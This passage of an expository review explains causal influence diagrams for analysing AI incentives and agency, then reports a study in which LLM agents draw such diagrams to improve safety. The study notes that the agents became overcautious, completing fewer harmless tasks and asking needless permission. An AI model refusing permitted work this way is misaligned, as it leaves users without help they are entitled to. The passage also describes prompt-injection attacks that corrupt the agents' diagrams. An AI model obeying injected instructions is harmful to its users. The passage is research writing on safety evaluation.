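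Causal influence diagrams also assume that the agent follows causal decision theory, meaning that it judges a decision only by what it causes. Consider two shops that run copies of the same pricing program. If both set a high price, each earns 3, and if both set a low price, each earns 1. If the prices differ, the cheaper shop earns 4 and the other earns 0. Neither program can affect the other's price, and a low price earns 1 more whatever the other shop charges, so a program that follows causal decision theory sets a low price. But a program that treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do compares 3 with 1 and sets a high price. A diagram with no arrow between the two prices would predict the wrong decision for this program.

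Another objection concerns the deterministic functions in a structural causal influence model. Everitt and colleagues report that Dawid argued in 2002 that modellers who use such functions must specify relationships they may know nothing about, and that an arbitrary choice can change the answer to a counterfactual question. He preferred to answer such questions with a suitable probabilistic model.

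Suppose that half of each racial group attends a good school. In one model, a coin toss decides each person's school regardless of race. In another, heads means a good school for group 1 and a bad school for group 2, and tails means the reverse. The attendance rates are identical, and no experiment could distinguish the models. But given the same coin toss, changing a person's race would always change their school in the second model and never in the first, so only the second gives race a response incentive.

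This is a serious difficulty when confirming a response incentive, but not when ruling one out. If no path leads from race to a requisite observation, no choice of functions can produce the incentive. Value of information is also unaffected, because it depends only on probabilities.

### What belongs in a decision node?

So far we have assumed that we know which parts of a system make decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find out. It defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would charge a different price if customers reacted differently, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

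In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. It tries to step left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Stepping right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left finds it with probability 0.3. If somebody changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will start stepping left.

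To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node, called a mechanism, for the rule that determines the variable. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. Experiments on the mechanisms then identify the nodes:

- A variable is a *decision* if its rule adapts to a change in another mechanism, but stops adapting once the variable has no effects.
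- A variable is a *utility* if a decision rule still adapts to changes in that variable's mechanism after we cut the variable off from its own effects.

The mouse's position is neither a decision nor a utility, because it matters only as a means to the cheese. If the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally, break ties consistently and can learn about every change.

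By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if the heater began to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. A decision node for a machine learning system therefore represents what training would produce in each environment. Testing this directly means retraining the system in altered environments, which is feasible in a small simulation but takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

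The method also exposes an ambiguity in the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, whose diagram admits no incentive to influence opinions. Suppose the click model learns from past users, as is common in practice. If posts changed people's opinions differently, the past data would differ, so the click model would predict different clicks and the recommender would learn a different policy. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the recommender therefore influences opinions in a goal-directed way. A click model that learns what the original user would choose avoids this problem, but the ordinary diagram is the same for both.

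Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust the graphical tests only when decision rules are the only mechanisms that depend on other mechanisms. This condition is easy to overlook because ordinary diagrams do not show mechanisms. For a recommender, a designer can check it by asking whether the reward function itself would change if users reacted differently.

They also examine a system related to the Q-learning system, the one whose incentive depended on how we drew its diagram. In the related system, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor follows the critic's advice. The procedure finds that the actor and the critic are both agents, with different utilities. A diagram in which only the critic makes decisions is therefore wrong, and the single-agent test does not apply to the correct diagram, which has two agents.

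*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on this work but criticises it. The procedure can find an agent in a model that includes mechanism variables but none in an essentially identical model that leaves them out. It also assumes that some variables represent utilities, and it gives a yes-or-no answer where a degree may be more appropriate. The first criticism is a problem for an auditor, who would want the answer to depend on the system rather than on how somebody drew it.

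### What does a utility node assume?

When a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum. Vassend (2026) notes in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* that analysts often assume this for convenience, and uses causal structure to work out when the assumption is justified.

The analysis starts from value sufficiency, which requires a diagram to include every shared effect of any two of its variables. For example, someone might judge that the value of drinking orange juice does not depend on what medication they take. If they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect, they should revise that judgment and add the side effect to the diagram.

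Vassend defines the value of x given y as what x adds once we already have y:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

The causal Markov condition for value states that, once we fix a variable's direct effects, its value does not depend on any other variable except its causes. Suppose a doctor gives an antibiotic that may relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and a risk factor makes the reaction more likely. The risk factor affects the antibiotic's value only through the reaction, so once we know whether the patient has the reaction, the risk factor makes no further difference.

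If the condition holds, total utility is the sum of each variable's value given its direct effects. Suppose relief alone is worth 10, an adverse reaction alone is worth −8, and both together are worth −5. In a diagram where neither has any effects, the sum is 2, which is 7 too high. On Vassend's account, the diagram probably omits a variable that both affect, such as length of hospital stay.

Vassend also gives a procedure for drawing the utility nodes. We add one utility node for each variable that has value of its own, and draw arrows to it from that variable and each of its direct effects. This reduces the number of judgements an analyst has to make. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations to value. If no variable has more than three direct effects, the analyst has to assign at most 20 × 2⁴ = 320 values with this procedure.

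The developer of an existing AI system can read its training objective as a formula, and so has less need to make assumptions about it. The condition is more useful when designers have to express what people want, for instance by adding a penalty for harm to a reward for speed. It allows the causes of an outcome to affect its value, so someone can consistently hold that being rejected because of race is worse than being rejected because of low grades. The theory does not yet cover uncertainty about the graph or causal structures with cycles.

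### Diagrams that language models draw

Drawing a diagram by hand takes time, and software can automate part of it. PyCID, which James Fox and colleagues released in 2021, lets a user build a causal influence diagram in Python. Ashurst and colleagues used it for their simulation. The graphical tests mostly involve searching for paths, which a computer can do quickly. A program can detect a cycle or a disconnected node, but it cannot determine whether gender affects high school.

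*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* goes further and has language models draw their own diagrams:

1. The model reads its task and the list of available actions. It then calls functions based on PyCID to add nodes and arrows, labelling each utility node as helpful or safety-related.
2. Another function checks the diagram for structural errors.
3. The program converts the diagram into text and adds it to the agent's prompt. The agent identifies which node matches its current stage and considers the consequences before it acts.
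4. After each action, the model can revise the diagram in the light of what it has observed.

In one task, a user asks an agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message. The request looks harmless, but the messages are about planning a theft, a risk that the first diagram does not include. After reading the messages, the model adds this risk to the diagram, and the agent refuses.

The researchers tested the method on RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 cases in which a coding agent receives harmful code or a request to write some. Each cell shows the percentage of cases the agent refused, then the percentage in which it carried out the harm.

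| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | Causal influence prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 / 70 | 31 / 54 | 47 / 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 / 73 | 26 / 46 | 48 / 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 / 64 | 42 / 43 | 51 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 / 73 | 22 / 60 | 35 / 52 |

On 35 high-risk tasks in MobileSafetyBench, where agents operate a simulated phone, the GPT-4o agent refused 80% with revisions to the influence diagram but only 37% without them. The 80% refusal rate was 54 percentage points higher than with a prompt that asked the agent to list safety considerations first. On RedCode-Exec, revisions made almost no difference, because the danger was already visible in the code.

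The improvement was smaller on AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests that agents with a safety prompt already refused fairly often. Agents also did worse on its harmless tasks, some of which look suspicious, such as buying distilled water on the dark web. In the phone tests, the GPT-4o and Claude agents completed up to 14% fewer low-risk tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading messages. Each action cost about three times as much as with the other prompts, though on RedCode-Exec a smaller model could draw the diagrams at half the cost with similar results.

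In ten further tasks, the phone displayed a malicious instruction, for example in a social media post. With the method, the GPT-4o agent resisted seven attacks instead of one, and the Claude agent resisted ten instead of seven. Gemini resisted only one attack and Qwen three, both with and without the method. Both models sometimes added incorrect nodes to the diagram in response to the malicious text. An attacker who can influence the diagram can therefore weaken the protection it is meant to provide.

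These results show that drawing a diagram can help a language model notice risks, at least for models from 2024. They are weaker evidence that the causal arrows matter, since writing any list of possible harms might have a similar effect. Comparing the method with a version that has the same nodes but scrambled arrows would help settle this. The results also do not test the theory of incentives, because nobody solves these diagrams for an optimal policy or uses them to predict what the agent will do.

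Evidence from audits of deployed systems would be more relevant to regulators than the applications that Everitt and colleagues list in *Agent Incentives*, which are all research papers on subjects such as reward tampering and whether people can interrupt a system. An auditor of a real admissions model would have to defend every missing arrow to people with an interest in disputing it, whereas in a hypothetical example an arrow can be left out by assumption.
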